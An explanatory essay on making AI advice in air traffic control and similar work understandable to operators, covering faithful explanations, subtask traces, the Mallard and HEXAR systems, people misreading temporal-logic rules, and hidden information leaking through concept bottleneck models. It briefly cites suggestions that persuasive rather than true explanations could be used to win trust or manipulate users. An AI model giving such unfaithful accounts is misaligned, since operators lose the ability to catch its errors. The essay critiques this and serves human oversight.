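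Everything a machine does has explanatory reasons, since something caused it. It is more doubtful that a machine can have motivating reasons, but something plays the same part in the first version of the advisory, where the geometry that favours a left turn also leads the system to advise one. In the second version, the geometry still favours the turn, but a habit leads the system to advise it. Knoks and Slavkovik give a human example of such a mismatch, a donor who gives to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. The donation is a good one, but the donor can't be relied on to make a good one next time.

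They also distinguish the reasons that contribute to a verdict from the verdict itself. If you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner to save a drowning child, the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, though a much weaker one. Similarly, "little delay" is still a reason for turning A left, even when the turn would bring it within 0.4 miles of B. A message can therefore list only true reasons and still support a terrible decision. To justify the turn overall, the message would also have to address the reasons against turning.

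### Must the reasons be the real ones?

Langley argues that an explanation must give genuine insight into why a system acted, and that a plausible rationalisation is not acceptable even when nobody can interpret how the system decides. He therefore wants developers to build systems that decide in transparent ways, and he rules out "opaque policies induced from large training sets". He would reject the second version of the advisory however safe its record. He wants a system to record the alternatives it considers and why it prefers one, retrieve the records relevant to a question, and give no more detail than the answer needs.

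Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, make a similar argument about robots that work among people. An account of what a robot did creates expectations about what it will do next, so it has to match the robot's real causes, purposes and norms. They argue that being able to predict the robot is not enough, and illustrate this with an example from philosophy. Someone can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, even though the shadow does not cause the pole to be that tall.

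Babic and colleagues conclude the opposite, that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can readily explain it. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol because it has gone through trials backed by institutions that deserve some confidence, even though researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Similarly, an appeals court examines whether the reasons in a trial judge's opinion are sound, without trying to find out what actually led the judge to the decision.

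Babic and colleagues agree with Langley that a rationalisation is not an explanation. One of the methods they criticise is LIME, a popular post hoc method that fits a simple linear formula to a complex model's behaviour around one case and presents the formula's weights as the explanation. The formula approximates the model only near that case, so the next case gets different weights. Langley would build other kinds of system, while Babic and colleagues would have people ask for justifications instead. They differ less on safety-critical work, because Babic and colleagues still favour simple, interpretable models for critical decisions where such models are feasible.

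Their main examples are people on the receiving end of a decision, such as a patient low on the waiting list for a kidney, and their argument is weaker for an operator. An appeals court mostly accepts the facts as the trial court found them, whereas a controller's job is largely to notice when the system has the facts wrong. They also imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that penalises patients who drive red sports cars, and they point out that understanding it would reduce people's trust. This shows that understanding is not sufficient for trust. But losing trust is the right response to such a system, and an explanation is what brought the flaw to light. Operators want to find such flaws, so in their case the example counts against the argument.

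In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) takes a position in between, arguing that a simplified account is often enough for judging a decision if it is short and lets people predict what the system will do. People already accept such accounts from each other. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that weighed with most members, not what happened in each councillor's brain. Zerilli also views LIME more favourably. Its inventors used it on a model that distinguished wolves from huskies and found that the model relied on snow in the background. The account was only an approximation, but it was enough for people to reject the model's reason as a bad one.

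Whether the account is adequate for the turn advisory depends largely on how well it predicts. Zerilli asks for accuracy significantly better than chance, and no worse than people achieve with the reasons that human decision makers give. That may be adequate for someone contesting a parole decision, who has time to look further. A controller who has 30 seconds, and who must catch nearly every unsound advisory, needs much higher accuracy. Zerilli himself wants deeper explanations in some situations, including malfunctions and decisions based on a correlation nobody can make sense of.

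### When the record stops applying

Trust in an unexplained system rests mainly on its record, which is an average over the conditions in which it has operated. Suppose again that one advisory in 200 is unsound, and that storms disrupt traffic on one day in 100. The system could have almost exactly this record if one advisory in 250 were unsound on ordinary days and one in 10 on stormy days. A controller who relied on the overall figure would underestimate the risk in a storm by a factor of 20. The record also provides no error rate for conditions in which the system has never operated.

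One of Zerilli's cases shows how an accurate record can mislead. A system may find that pneumonia patients with asthma recover unusually well, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on this correlation and gave these patients less care, it would remove the likely cause of their good recovery. The second version of the advisory has the same weakness. It tends to turn traffic left, which made sense while the military zone was active. If the air force gives up the zone and the airlines move their routes, the advisory will still turn traffic left although the reason for doing so has gone, and this will not be evident from a safe record in earlier years.

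A faithful explanation lets the controller work out for herself whether a change matters. The first version's rule doesn't use the military zone, so she need not worry when the zone closes. Storms matter because pilots ask by voice to go around them, and the system misses those turns. She can conclude this on her first stormy day, without waiting for enough bad advisories to show up in the statistics.

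Those who would trust an unexplained system can limit its use to conditions in which it has been tested. Testers can run it through simulated storms, and a regulator can approve it only for the conditions it has passed, much as drug regulators approve a medicine only for some patients. This sensible approach deals with every change that somebody thought of in advance, but someone still has to notice when conditions leave the approved range, and the operator is often the only person who can. Post hoc accounts do not solve this problem either, because a simplified account that predicts the system well in ordinary traffic may fail in the same unusual conditions as the system.

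The point about unfamiliar conditions seems to be a strong reply to arguments from past success, but it doesn't give the controller enough reason to accept Langley's position in full. Engineers can give part of a faithful explanation even for an opaque model, because they know which data reach it, whether or not they know what it does with them. "This system does not receive voice clearances" is true of both versions of the advisory, takes a second to read, and would have helped in both of the dangerous cases.

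### What the controller needs the reasons for

To accept advice, she needs a justification she can check in the time available. If she has confirmed that B will hold its heading, that A will pass 6.8 miles behind it and that no other aircraft is near, she can accept this turn without knowing how the system arrived at it. In practice she cannot check everything in 30 seconds, and some knowledge of how the system works helps her decide what to check first.

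Miller suggests that if the goal is to win a person's trust, a convincing account could sometimes matter more than the true cause, for instance where it leads the person to act in a positive way. But this requires the designer to know the right action, and the controller is there for the cases where the designer doesn't know it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues list four purposes that reasons serve in law, including improving the decision and letting people contest it. They conclude that machine explanations for users serve only one of the four well, which is strengthening the authority of whoever decides, and they worry that people or machines could use this to manipulate users.

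To catch an error, she needs an account of what the system assumed. A justification that states its assumptions can show her that this turn is wrong. A faithful explanation, which tells her that the system really did rely on B's old heading, also gives her reason to distrust its other advisories about B for the next few minutes, and those about any other aircraft avoiding the storm. Arnold and colleagues make a related point about a robot that drops an object. Its grip may have failed, or it may have wrongly registered an instruction to let go. The two faults look the same from outside but need different responses.

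If she has to report the incident to a superior, she will need to justify her own decision and explain the system's. Her justification should state what she knew and why accepting or refusing the turn was reasonable. The explanation should preferably come from a stored record of the kind Langley describes. If she copies "safely behind B with little delay" into her report as the system's reason, the engineers may spend weeks on the program that writes the messages when the fault is in what the model learned.

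Faithful explanations matter most for learning the system. Miller considers learning the main function of explanation, and cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations to build a stable model for prediction and control. A sound justification that the system never used will give her the wrong model. After a year of correct messages about geometry, she would confidently expect the second version to turn A right when B comes from the right. A trainee who is learning the job as well as the system has a further need, which Clancey found in his medical students. The trainee should know why the system keeps 6 miles when the rule is 5, because one day no turn may leave 6, and someone will have to decide whether 5.3 is enough.

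## How can a decision be broken into subtasks a person can follow?

Bainbridge wanted operators to be able to go back through a computer's sequence of decisions and see how much of it they agreed with. To make the sequence readable enough for this, designers can build the system out of subtasks, each with a purpose, inputs and an output that the operator recognises, and keep a record that links them, called a subtask trace. When the system gives bad advice, the controller or an engineer can search the trace for the subtask where it went wrong.

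In a system built from subtasks, each output is the next subtask's input. As long as nothing else passes between the steps, a record of these outputs shows results that were used to make the decision. Changing one of those results can change the decision. The operator can check each subtask's input and output, even if the subtask itself is opaque. In contrast, a post hoc explanation of a single opaque model may not match the process behind the decision.

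### Steps that people can read

Wahde and Virgolin (2021) call such steps "interpretable primitives" in *The five Is*. They want conversational programs to make decisions by combining simple operations, such as sorting a list or fetching an item, whose purpose and workings are both easy to understand. They would still let neural networks interpret what the user is asking and vary the wording of the reply.

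In one example, a user asks for the second largest city in France. The program finds all French cities, sorts them by population, takes the second and reads off its name. Each operation comes with a description, so the program can easily turn the sequence into an explanation in plain English.

The sequence contains a mistake. Ascending order puts the smallest city first, so the program would name the second smallest city in France. Wahde and Virgolin repeat the mistake in their explanation and in a sample dialogue where a user teaches the program this procedure. In a way this supports their approach, because anyone who reads the second step carefully can find the mistake and correct it by changing one word. A wrong name from a neural network would not show where the error was. But Wahde and Virgolin evidently missed the mistake themselves, so a readable record does not guarantee that readers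 will notice its errors.

### Finding the steps in an operator's work

Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, propose a method for finding subtasks that suit the people who do the work. A railway dispatcher thinks about trains and disruptions, while sorting and fetching are natural units for a programmer. They want to replace one large autonomous AI with many small ones, each a primitive, while a person sets the strategy and priorities and directs which primitives to use. In their view, explanations alone do not help someone whose role is still to watch and approve.

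The method has three steps:

1. Researchers interview or observe operators to learn what they do and why. They settle the overall goal, such as managing a disruption, and then collect the tasks, the subtasks and the subgoal behind each phase of the work.
2. They arrange this material as a hierarchical task analysis, a tree with the overall goal at the top, subgoals below it, and tasks and subtasks further down. The tree shows what each subtask is for.
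3. They scan the tree from the bottom up and rate each unit low, medium or high on three criteria. A unit that scores high on all three is a candidate primitive. If a unit falls short, they move up a level and rate the larger unit that contains it.

| Criterion | What the raters ask about a unit |
|---|---|
| Clarity of purpose | Does it serve the higher goal directly? Is it clear which objects it concerns? Does its name convey its purpose to someone who knows the context? |
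| Process transparency | Does it perform one recognisable type of action, such as checking or comparing? Can the raters list the information it needs? |
| Granularity | Does it have a clear start, end, input and output? Does it combine with other units without hidden side effects? Can a person manage it without overload? |

Their example of a bad unit is "select the best rerouting strategy", which bundles several actions and trade-offs. A better one is "identify trains affected by the disruption" at a given place during a given time window. Its purpose is clear, and a dispatcher can state the rule it follows, which is to include every train whose planned route crosses that section of track within the window. If a train is missing from the list, the dispatcher can check its route to see whether it belongs there.

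Scanning upwards makes sense when the smallest units are too small to mean anything on their own. But a unit can also fail because it contains too much, and moving up a level only makes it bigger, so the researchers would have to split it further or leave it to a person. Dettling and colleagues would probably leave the choice of rerouting strategy to the dispatcher, since they want people to make strategic decisions.

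Process transparency is also weaker than it sounds. It requires only a recognisable action and a list of inputs, and Dettling and colleagues say people need not understand the AI's internal mechanism. A neural network that listed the affected trains could score high on both indicators, although Wahde and Virgolin would also want its way of working to be easy to understand.

Dettling and colleagues published the method in July 2026 and have not yet built any primitives with it or tested it with users. The work belongs to AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, which runs until March 2027 according to the *AI4REALNET* entry from FHNW, the Swiss university where most of the researchers work. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes the project's evaluation framework, which has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. Dettling and colleagues plan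 to evaluate the primitives for system performance and human acceptance. Acceptance would be a weak measure of understanding, because a dispatcher may be happy with a set of primitives and still fail to notice when one of them goes wrong.

### The turn as five subtasks

The turn advisory can be divided into five subtasks. For the crossing of aircraft A and B, the version of the system that works from a forecast and a 6-mile rule might leave this record, with a third aircraft, C, added to the example:

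| Subtask | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Radar and transponder reports | A and B at the same level, both at 480 knots; A is 24 miles from where the tracks cross and B 22.5; C is 1,000 feet above A |
| 2. Predict tracks | Positions from subtask 1; flight plans; clearances entered in the system (none for B) | All three hold their heading and level |
| 3. Find the conflict | Predicted tracks; the 5-mile and 1,000-foot rule | A and B will pass 1.1 miles apart in 2.9 minutes |
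| 4. List the options | Predicted tracks; possible turns and climbs for A | Left 15 degrees leaves 5.3 miles, left 20 leaves 6.8, right 20 leaves 4.7, right 25 leaves 6.1; a climb of 1,000 feet conflicts with C |
| 5. Choose | The options; the rule "smallest turn that leaves at least 6 miles" | Turn A left 20 degrees |

This answers several questions that the message "because of aircraft B" did not. A right turn would have to be 25 degrees, and a climb would take A to C's level. Both answers come from the fourth row, so the controller can get them only if the system stores the options it rejected.

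"Choose" is a doubtful unit by Dettling's criteria, since it resembles "select the best rerouting strategy". It is acceptable here because it applies a single rule that anyone can state. If the system also weighed fuel, storms and pilots' preferences in a way nobody could state, the fifth row would again combine several trade-offs. Dettling and colleagues would have the controller set the rule, for example by telling the system to prefer level changes today.

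Suppose again that the controller has approved a 25-degree right turn for B by voice, which makes the advised turn unsafe. The advice in the fifth row follows correctly from the fourth, and the fourth and third follow correctly from the second. The second row differs from what she knows, because it has B holding its heading and its inputs include no clearance for B. If the system lets her enter the clearance there, it can rerun the later subtasks. Subtask 3 then shows that B will pass 6.1 miles behind A, so there is no conflict and no need for another turn. She has corrected the decision without working out the geometry herself, and she knows that the prediction program worked correctly with the information it had.

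Faults elsewhere would look different:

- If detection is at fault, an aircraft on her radar screen may be missing from the first row.
- If the search for conflicts is at fault, the third row may report a conflict between two aircraft that the second row keeps 1,000 feet apart.
- If the list of options is at fault, it may contain no right turns, because the system's map still shows a military zone that closed this morning.
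- If the choice is at fault, the system may advise 15 degrees although the fourth row shows that this leaves only 5.3 miles.

In general, a subtask is faulty if its inputs are right but its output is wrong. An engineer can check all five subtasks this way, but a controller with only 30 seconds cannot. Engineers can test subtasks 3 to 5 thoroughly before the system goes into service, because they consist of arithmetic and fixed rules. But subtasks 1 and 2 depend on facts about the present traffic, and the controller sometimes has better information about these than the system does. If she can check only one thing, it should probably be the predicted tracks.

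### Mallard, an agent that keeps its plans

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a research program that organises its decisions in a similar way. It works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS routes, with an extra lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side of each route. Mallard would move A to the left lane rather than turn it by 20 degrees. The left and right lanes are 7 nautical miles apart and each aircraft stays within 1 mile of its lane, so two aircraft in opposite lanes stay at least 5 miles apart.

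Mallard builds its plans from conditions, such as "lateral separation exceeds 5 miles", and actions, which are ordinary controllers' instructions. A planned action P combines an action A with one condition that triggers it and another that shows it is complete:

P = ⟨C_trigger, A, C_completion⟩

A manoeuvre consists of several planned actions. For example, Mallard may move two aircraft into separate lanes, hold them there until they have passed each other, and return them to their routes. Each aircraft's flight plan is a sequence of manoeuvres, and these plans together form the plan for the airspace. A controller who wonders about an instruction can look up which manoeuvre it belongs to and what will trigger it. Most triggers refer to positions rather than clock times, so the plan still makes sense if the wind delays an aircraft.

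Every few seconds, Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic, with variations in the wind and in how quickly pilots respond. It also checks what would happen if the aircraft lost radio contact for 15 minutes. If any aircraft come too close, it deals with the earliest conflict first:

1. It classifies the conflict by whether the aircraft are climbing or descending, the angle between their tracks, and their relative speed. There are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 types.
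2. It traces the conflict back to the planned action immediately responsible, such as "keep to the centre of the route".
3. It replaces only that part of the plan, using the first strategy on a ranked list drawn from controllers' practice. The general list starts with a move to parallel lanes, followed by a descent and a climb.
4. It simulates the whole airspace again. If the change has caused a new conflict, perhaps with another aircraft, it tries to solve that as well. After three changes without success, it goes back and tries the next strategy.

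With five strategies for each conflict, the search covers at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 revised plans. If none is safe, Mallard sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller.

Mallard keeps a history that links each conflict to its type, the strategy selected and the resulting change of plan, and controllers can replay it step by step. This explanation is faithful because it comes from the search itself. But Mallard stops at the first safe plan it finds, so the true answer to "why not a climb?" may be that a climb is lower on its list of strategies and Mallard never tried it. In that case, a controller would be wrong to assume that Mallard compared the two and found the climb worse. The list also omits the experts' reasons for ranking one strategy above another, much the same gap that Clancey found in MYCIN.

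The evidence so far is limited. Kent and colleagues took UK controllers and instructors through example scenarios, and report that the participants found Mallard's logic broadly familiar and its manoeuvres sound. In early tests on a few simple scenarios from controllers' training, Mallard resolved conflicts without creating new ones. Tests on the full set of training scenarios are still to come, as are any measurements of what controllers gain from the record. Kent and colleagues propose showing the whole record in training and later review, but only the planned tracks, instructions and alerts during live work.

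### Systems of many components

A decision can also pass through components that work on different principles. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. An investigator asks the car's system why it did not stop. The answer is that another car was close behind and no other manoeuvre was possible. The investigator follows up on the second part and eventually learns that the image-processing module had not recognised the pedestrian as human, because the packages they were carrying hid them. An explanation of only the component that chose the manoeuvre would have missed the origin of the error.

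Winikoff proposes giving every component its own recorder and explainer, with one interface that passes each question to the right component. An answer that depends on another component's output includes a link to that component for follow-up questions. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, would instead send all information to one central program, which chooses between plans that people wrote in advance and records what triggered each choice. Learned models would do only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects. For example, an inspector in a nuclear waste store could ask why a robot cannot go to a certain point. The program would do a dry run of the instruction and report that the point is too close to a storage drum.

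Both of these are only proposals. Winikoff also points out that questions of the form "why did you not do Y?" are difficult, because a system can tag each action with the component that chose it but cannot tag an action that never happened. To answer them, the recorders would have to store the alternatives as well, or the explainers would have to rerun the components. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, had already asked for such records, including what the system expected from each alternative.

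*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to Winikoff's design, built for a robot that helps people at home. The robot's five modules plan tasks, move it between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend pizzas. Each module has an explainer suited to it. For example, the navigation explainer uses a language model to read the logs, while the explainer for help requests uses a causal model to work out what would have made a request succeed. A selector sends each question to one explainer. It chooses the explainer by a fixed rule if a module has failed or the plan is invalid, and otherwise uses a language model to choose based on the question's wording.

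Love and colleagues staged 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a person who refuses to help. They used three versions of the robot's task in each situation and three questions for each version, for a total of 180 variations. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the same logs and data, and with a version that ran all five explainers and had a language model merge the answers.

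| Method | Found the root cause | Included a false statement | Found the cause with nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 seconds |
| One language model reads everything | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 seconds |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 seconds |

The merged version nearly always included the right answer, but it often added a wrong one. When the robot could not move because it was charging, HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged version added the false claim that the robot's plan had been incorrect. An operator would have had to work out which part to believe.

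HEXAR's explanations were accurate in these tests, but there was no user study to show whether they helped anyone understand the robot better. Three of the researchers scored the answers without knowing which method had produced them, and they rarely disagreed. The language model was small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, so a stronger one might do better with the raw logs. HEXAR's structure makes it easier to find the right module, but its explanation of that module may still be unfaithful because the explainers are mostly post hoc methods, including LIME for the pizzas.

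The selector made one mistake in 180. The planner had left out a trip to the living room, and when asked why the robot had not gone there, the selector chose the navigation explainer, which had no useful information. Nothing had visibly failed, so the fixed rule did not apply. The missing clearance for aircraft B is the same kind of fault, since every component works and none reports an error. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) outlines an idea that might help, in which subsystems have to defend their actions to each other in a common symbolic language. The hope is to anticipate failures as well as explain them afterwards.

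### A readable result between two learned models

Learned models can also work in readable steps. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes an eye-scan system that the AI company DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One neural network turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map that labels each point with one of 15 classes, such as a type of tissue, a sign of disease or a fault in the image. A second network uses only this map to estimate which diseases are present and recommend how urgently to refer the patient. A doctor cannot follow how either network works, but can compare the map with the scan to check whether the system has, for example, mistaken fluid for healthy tissue.

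The map let De Fauw and colleagues locate a fault. When they used scans from another manufacturer's machine, the proportion of wrong referrals rose from 5.5% to 46.6%. The maps showed that the first network had labelled unfamiliar-looking tissue as additional layers of the retina. The researchers retrained that network with 152 scans from the new machine and left the second network unchanged. The system then made 4 errors in 116 patients, or 3.4%. With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

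The system used five copies of the first network, trained separately. On the new machine's scans, these copies produced five very different maps, so a doctor could have seen that something was wrong without knowing the right answer.

### What does it cost to go through human concepts?

Requiring a system to decide from a map or a list of options might make its decisions worse. Because the map is derived from the scan, the best possible decision based on the scan is at least as good as the best possible one based on the map. But real systems fall short of the best possible decision, and with limited training data, a model may learn more easily if people have already specified what it should detect.

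De Fauw and colleagues tested this by training a network to go straight from the scan to the referral. It too was wrong in 5.5% of cases. The comparison used 997 patients, and an error rate between 3.9% and 7.3% would have counted as no significant difference, so the test could have missed a small loss of accuracy. The map also required experts to mark up slices from 877 scans by hand to train the first network, work that the direct network did not need.

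Other evidence is also fairly encouraging. *iERM*, a 2023 paper on grading a membrane that can form on the retina, reports that a similar two-stage system did better than a conventional single model on its own data and on two outside datasets. Love and colleagues cite research on object-searching robots in which single networks could do well in simulation but modular systems did better in the real world. Wahde and Virgolin see no fundamental reason why interpretability should reduce performance, though they concede it is far from clear whether systems built on their principles could match opaque ones on current computers.

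The eye scans are a favourable case because ophthalmologists already knew which tissues mattered. The map also allows only one label at each point. De Fauw and colleagues accept that this may not be enough when a diagnosis depends on something the labels leave out, such as the degree of inflammation. Training the second network further would not help, because it would never receive that information.

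Errors can also build up from one subtask to the next. If each of the five subtasks in the turn advisory is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result, the advice is right only about 95% of the time (0.99 to the fifth power). Engineers can reduce these errors by training the subtasks together, but the subtasks may then learn to pass on information that does not appear in the record.

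Mallard's design limits the range of solutions it can find. It can use only the manoeuvres in its library, and it may miss a shorter route because it stops at the first safe plan. It may also be unable to handle dense clusters of aircraft because it treats conflicts in pairs. People would have to take over when severe weather forces aircraft off the fixed routes. Kent and colleagues have not yet measured how much extra fuel use or delay these limits cause, or compared Mallard with human controllers.

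Some of these drawbacks may be small. In the crossing of A and B, a system free to choose any angle would turn A left by about 17.3 degrees, which leaves almost exactly 6 miles between them. The version that works in steps of 5 degrees chooses 20, which is easier to say and check. If A flies 24 miles on the new heading and then returns to its route at the same angle, the rounding adds about 0.7 miles, or five seconds of flight.

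A larger loss of accuracy could still be worthwhile if the steps help operators catch errors. In an invented example, an opaque system gives unsound advice once in 200 times and controllers catch half of it, so they follow unsound advice once in 400 times. A system with a readable trace gives unsound advice more often, once in 150 times, but controllers catch 90% of it, so they follow unsound advice only once in 1,500 times. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the trace raises the catch rate from 50% to 90%. De Fauw, Kent, Love and their colleagues did not measure how many errors people catch with and without such a trace.

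## When does a readable record of steps mislead?

A subtask trace helps the controller only if she reads it correctly and the listed steps produced the decision. Experiments have shown that people misread rules that are clear to a logician, and that learned models can pass information from step to step without it appearing in the record.

### Rules that people misread

Engineers who want an exact record often use temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. The operator G ("globally") means that a condition holds at every moment of an interval, and F ("finally") means that it holds at one moment or more. For the turn advisory, an engineer might specify A's movements over the next 15 minutes like this:

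G[0,15] (A is at least 5 miles from B) and F[0,15] (A is within 1 mile of its route)

This allows A to turn left and never come back, although it seems to require A to keep clear of B and then return to its route. A is on its route at minute 0, so it meets the second condition before the turn starts. Starting the second interval at minute 5 doesn't fully solve the problem, because A could cross its route and leave it again on the other side. Each condition is easy to read, but seeing everything the two allow together is much harder.

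Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people can do this. They showed 62 adults positions from a game of capture the flag played on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting close to the red players, who never moved. Each position came with a specification of blue's movements in signal temporal logic (STL). Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win (making it valid), some would lose, or no plan could meet it. After an introduction and some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn from a set of 60. Some specifications appeared as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

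Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they were also usually wrong when a specification allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Participants who knew more formal logic did somewhat better (correlation 0.28), but the 13 who knew it best were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Across all participants, confidence was only about a tenth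 of a standard deviation higher for correct answers.

The experiment is a limited guide to control rooms. Everyone was new to the task, the training was brief, and a mistake cost a participant less than a dollar. A working controller would probably notice an aircraft that never returned to its route. On the other hand, the game was simpler than most real work, since the opponents stood still and no specification had more than 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to real systems.

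The task also differs from the controller's, because participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed, while a controller with an advisory has one plan to check. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students and researchers who already knew a related logic judged whether single sequences of events met a specification. The students and researchers did better, but were again weakest when the right answer was no. So the 45% is probably more relevant to the engineers and assessors who approve a system's rules than to a controller checking one turn, but the tendency to say yes is a problem for all of them.

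### Can people learn to read them?

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve the results with active learning, in which students work through examples themselves. They gave 55 adults ten cases each, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group only had to answer. A second group first had to draw plans that met the specification, either three winning plans to answer "valid" or one losing plan to answer "invalid". A third group did the same, but a program rejected any plan that broke the specification.

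The three groups' scores of 62%, 66% and 67% did not differ significantly, although the groups that drew plans took about twice as long. The overall average of 65% does not show progress since the first experiment, because guessing between two answers gives 50%.

The drawings suggest why people made mistakes. When a specification was invalid, people who got the answer wrong were more likely than the others to have drawn plans that correctly met it. They apparently understood the rules well enough to follow them, but found only winning plans and missed the losing ones. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing plans, or having a program find them. The second idea seems especially promising because a program can search far more plans than a person can. The controller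 then only has to say whether one particular plan is acceptable, which is much closer to her normal work.

More practice might still help, since Hurley and colleagues tested only a single session. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor for people who already know some logic. The tutor chooses new questions based on each learner's past mistakes. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common mistake, at 29% of the errors, was to assume that a condition holds permanently when the formula does not require it, for example by reading "A is on its route at some moment" as "A returns to its route and stays there". Prasad and colleagues do not report whether users improve.

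A thesis on teaching people to predict a robot's behaviour provides some evidence for practising on errors. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had people correct wrong demonstrations of a robot's behaviour and explain their reasoning, and reports that this helped them remember the robot's policy. But remembering a policy is a different task from finding the flaw in a specification, and this study also used simple grid worlds.

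### Long traces and combined errors

A longer trace gives the reader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that the controller reads each of the advisory's five steps correctly 95% of the time, and that her mistakes are independent of each other. She then reads all five correctly only 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). The figure falls quickly as steps are added:

| Number of steps | All correct, if each is read correctly 90% of the time | If 95% | If 99% |
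|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A tired controller may misread several steps in one trace and none in the next. If we don't assume independence, the 77% could be anywhere from 75%, if she never makes two mistakes in the same trace, to 95%, if her mistakes always come together. Many misreadings are also harmless because they would not change what she does. But 30 seconds for five steps leaves only six seconds for each, and if she is like the participants in the game, she is more likely to accept a bad step than to question a good one. This is a reason to use fewer steps, as long as no step is so large that it hides several judgements.

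Reading every step correctly does not help an operator if no single step contains the fault. Suppose that aircraft D flies parallel to A, at the same level and speed, 15 miles to its left. The system advises A to turn left 20 degrees because of B and, at the same moment, advises D to turn right 20 degrees because of another aircraft, E. The calculation for A assumes that D will hold its heading, and the calculation for D assumes that A will. If only one of them turns and flies 24 miles on the new heading, A and D stay nearly 7 miles apart. If both turn, they collide after about 2 minutes and 45 seconds.

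Each trace is correct given what the system knew when it started the calculation, but no step checks the two pieces of advice against each other. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". The error here is in the requirements, because the program did what its designers asked for and they forgot to ask for the extra check. Mallard's repeated simulation of the whole airspace should catch this conflict, but designers can check only for interactions that they think of or that their simulation covers.

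### Hidden information in the steps

Even when the controller reads every step correctly and the steps fit together, the decision may depend on something other than those steps. Researchers have studied this mainly in concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks with two parts. The first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and the second uses those concepts to predict the answer, such as the species. A person can look at the concepts, correct any that are wrong and have the second part predict the answer again.

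However, each concept is usually a score between 0 and 1, which can contain more information than a yes or a no. Suppose the version of the turn advisory trained on past controllers' decisions is such a model. One of its concepts is "traffic above blocks a climb", but none covers the military zone that led those controllers to turn traffic left. During training, the first part may come to give "traffic above" a score of 0.93 when the zone is active and 0.99 when it is not. The controller's screen correctly shows "yes" in both cases, but the second part uses the difference to choose the direction of the turn. If the controller confirms the concept by setting it to exactly 1, she may change that direction without knowing why.

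This is called leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it by comparing how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals. For a concept c, its predicted score ĉ and the answer y, the leakage is

(I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y), or zero if this is negative.

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For example, suppose the answer is yes when at least one of two independent concepts is true, and each is true half the time. Knowing the first concept removes about 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. If the first concept's predicted score also varies slightly with the second concept, the score can remove all of the uncertainty, and the leakage is then the difference, 0.62. A second measure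 applies the same calculation to pairs of concepts, to check whether one concept's score reveals too much about another.

Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on an artificial dataset. Both predicted the concepts correctly more than 99% of the time and gave the right answer about 99% of the time. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, as an operator correcting every step would. One model did as well as possible with the true concepts, while the other fell 30 percentage points short of that level. In similar comparisons on two other datasets, the model with more leakage fell short by 14 and 67 points. An operator who corrected such a model would therefore have made its answers worse. However, the test cannot rule out leakage, because a model that does well after such corrections may still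 have some.

Other tests check whether the concepts can predict answers they should not be able to. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". One way to detect this is to keep only the concepts that are irrelevant to the answer and see how well they predict it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another measure, based on information theory, in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, but they tested it mostly on synthetic data.

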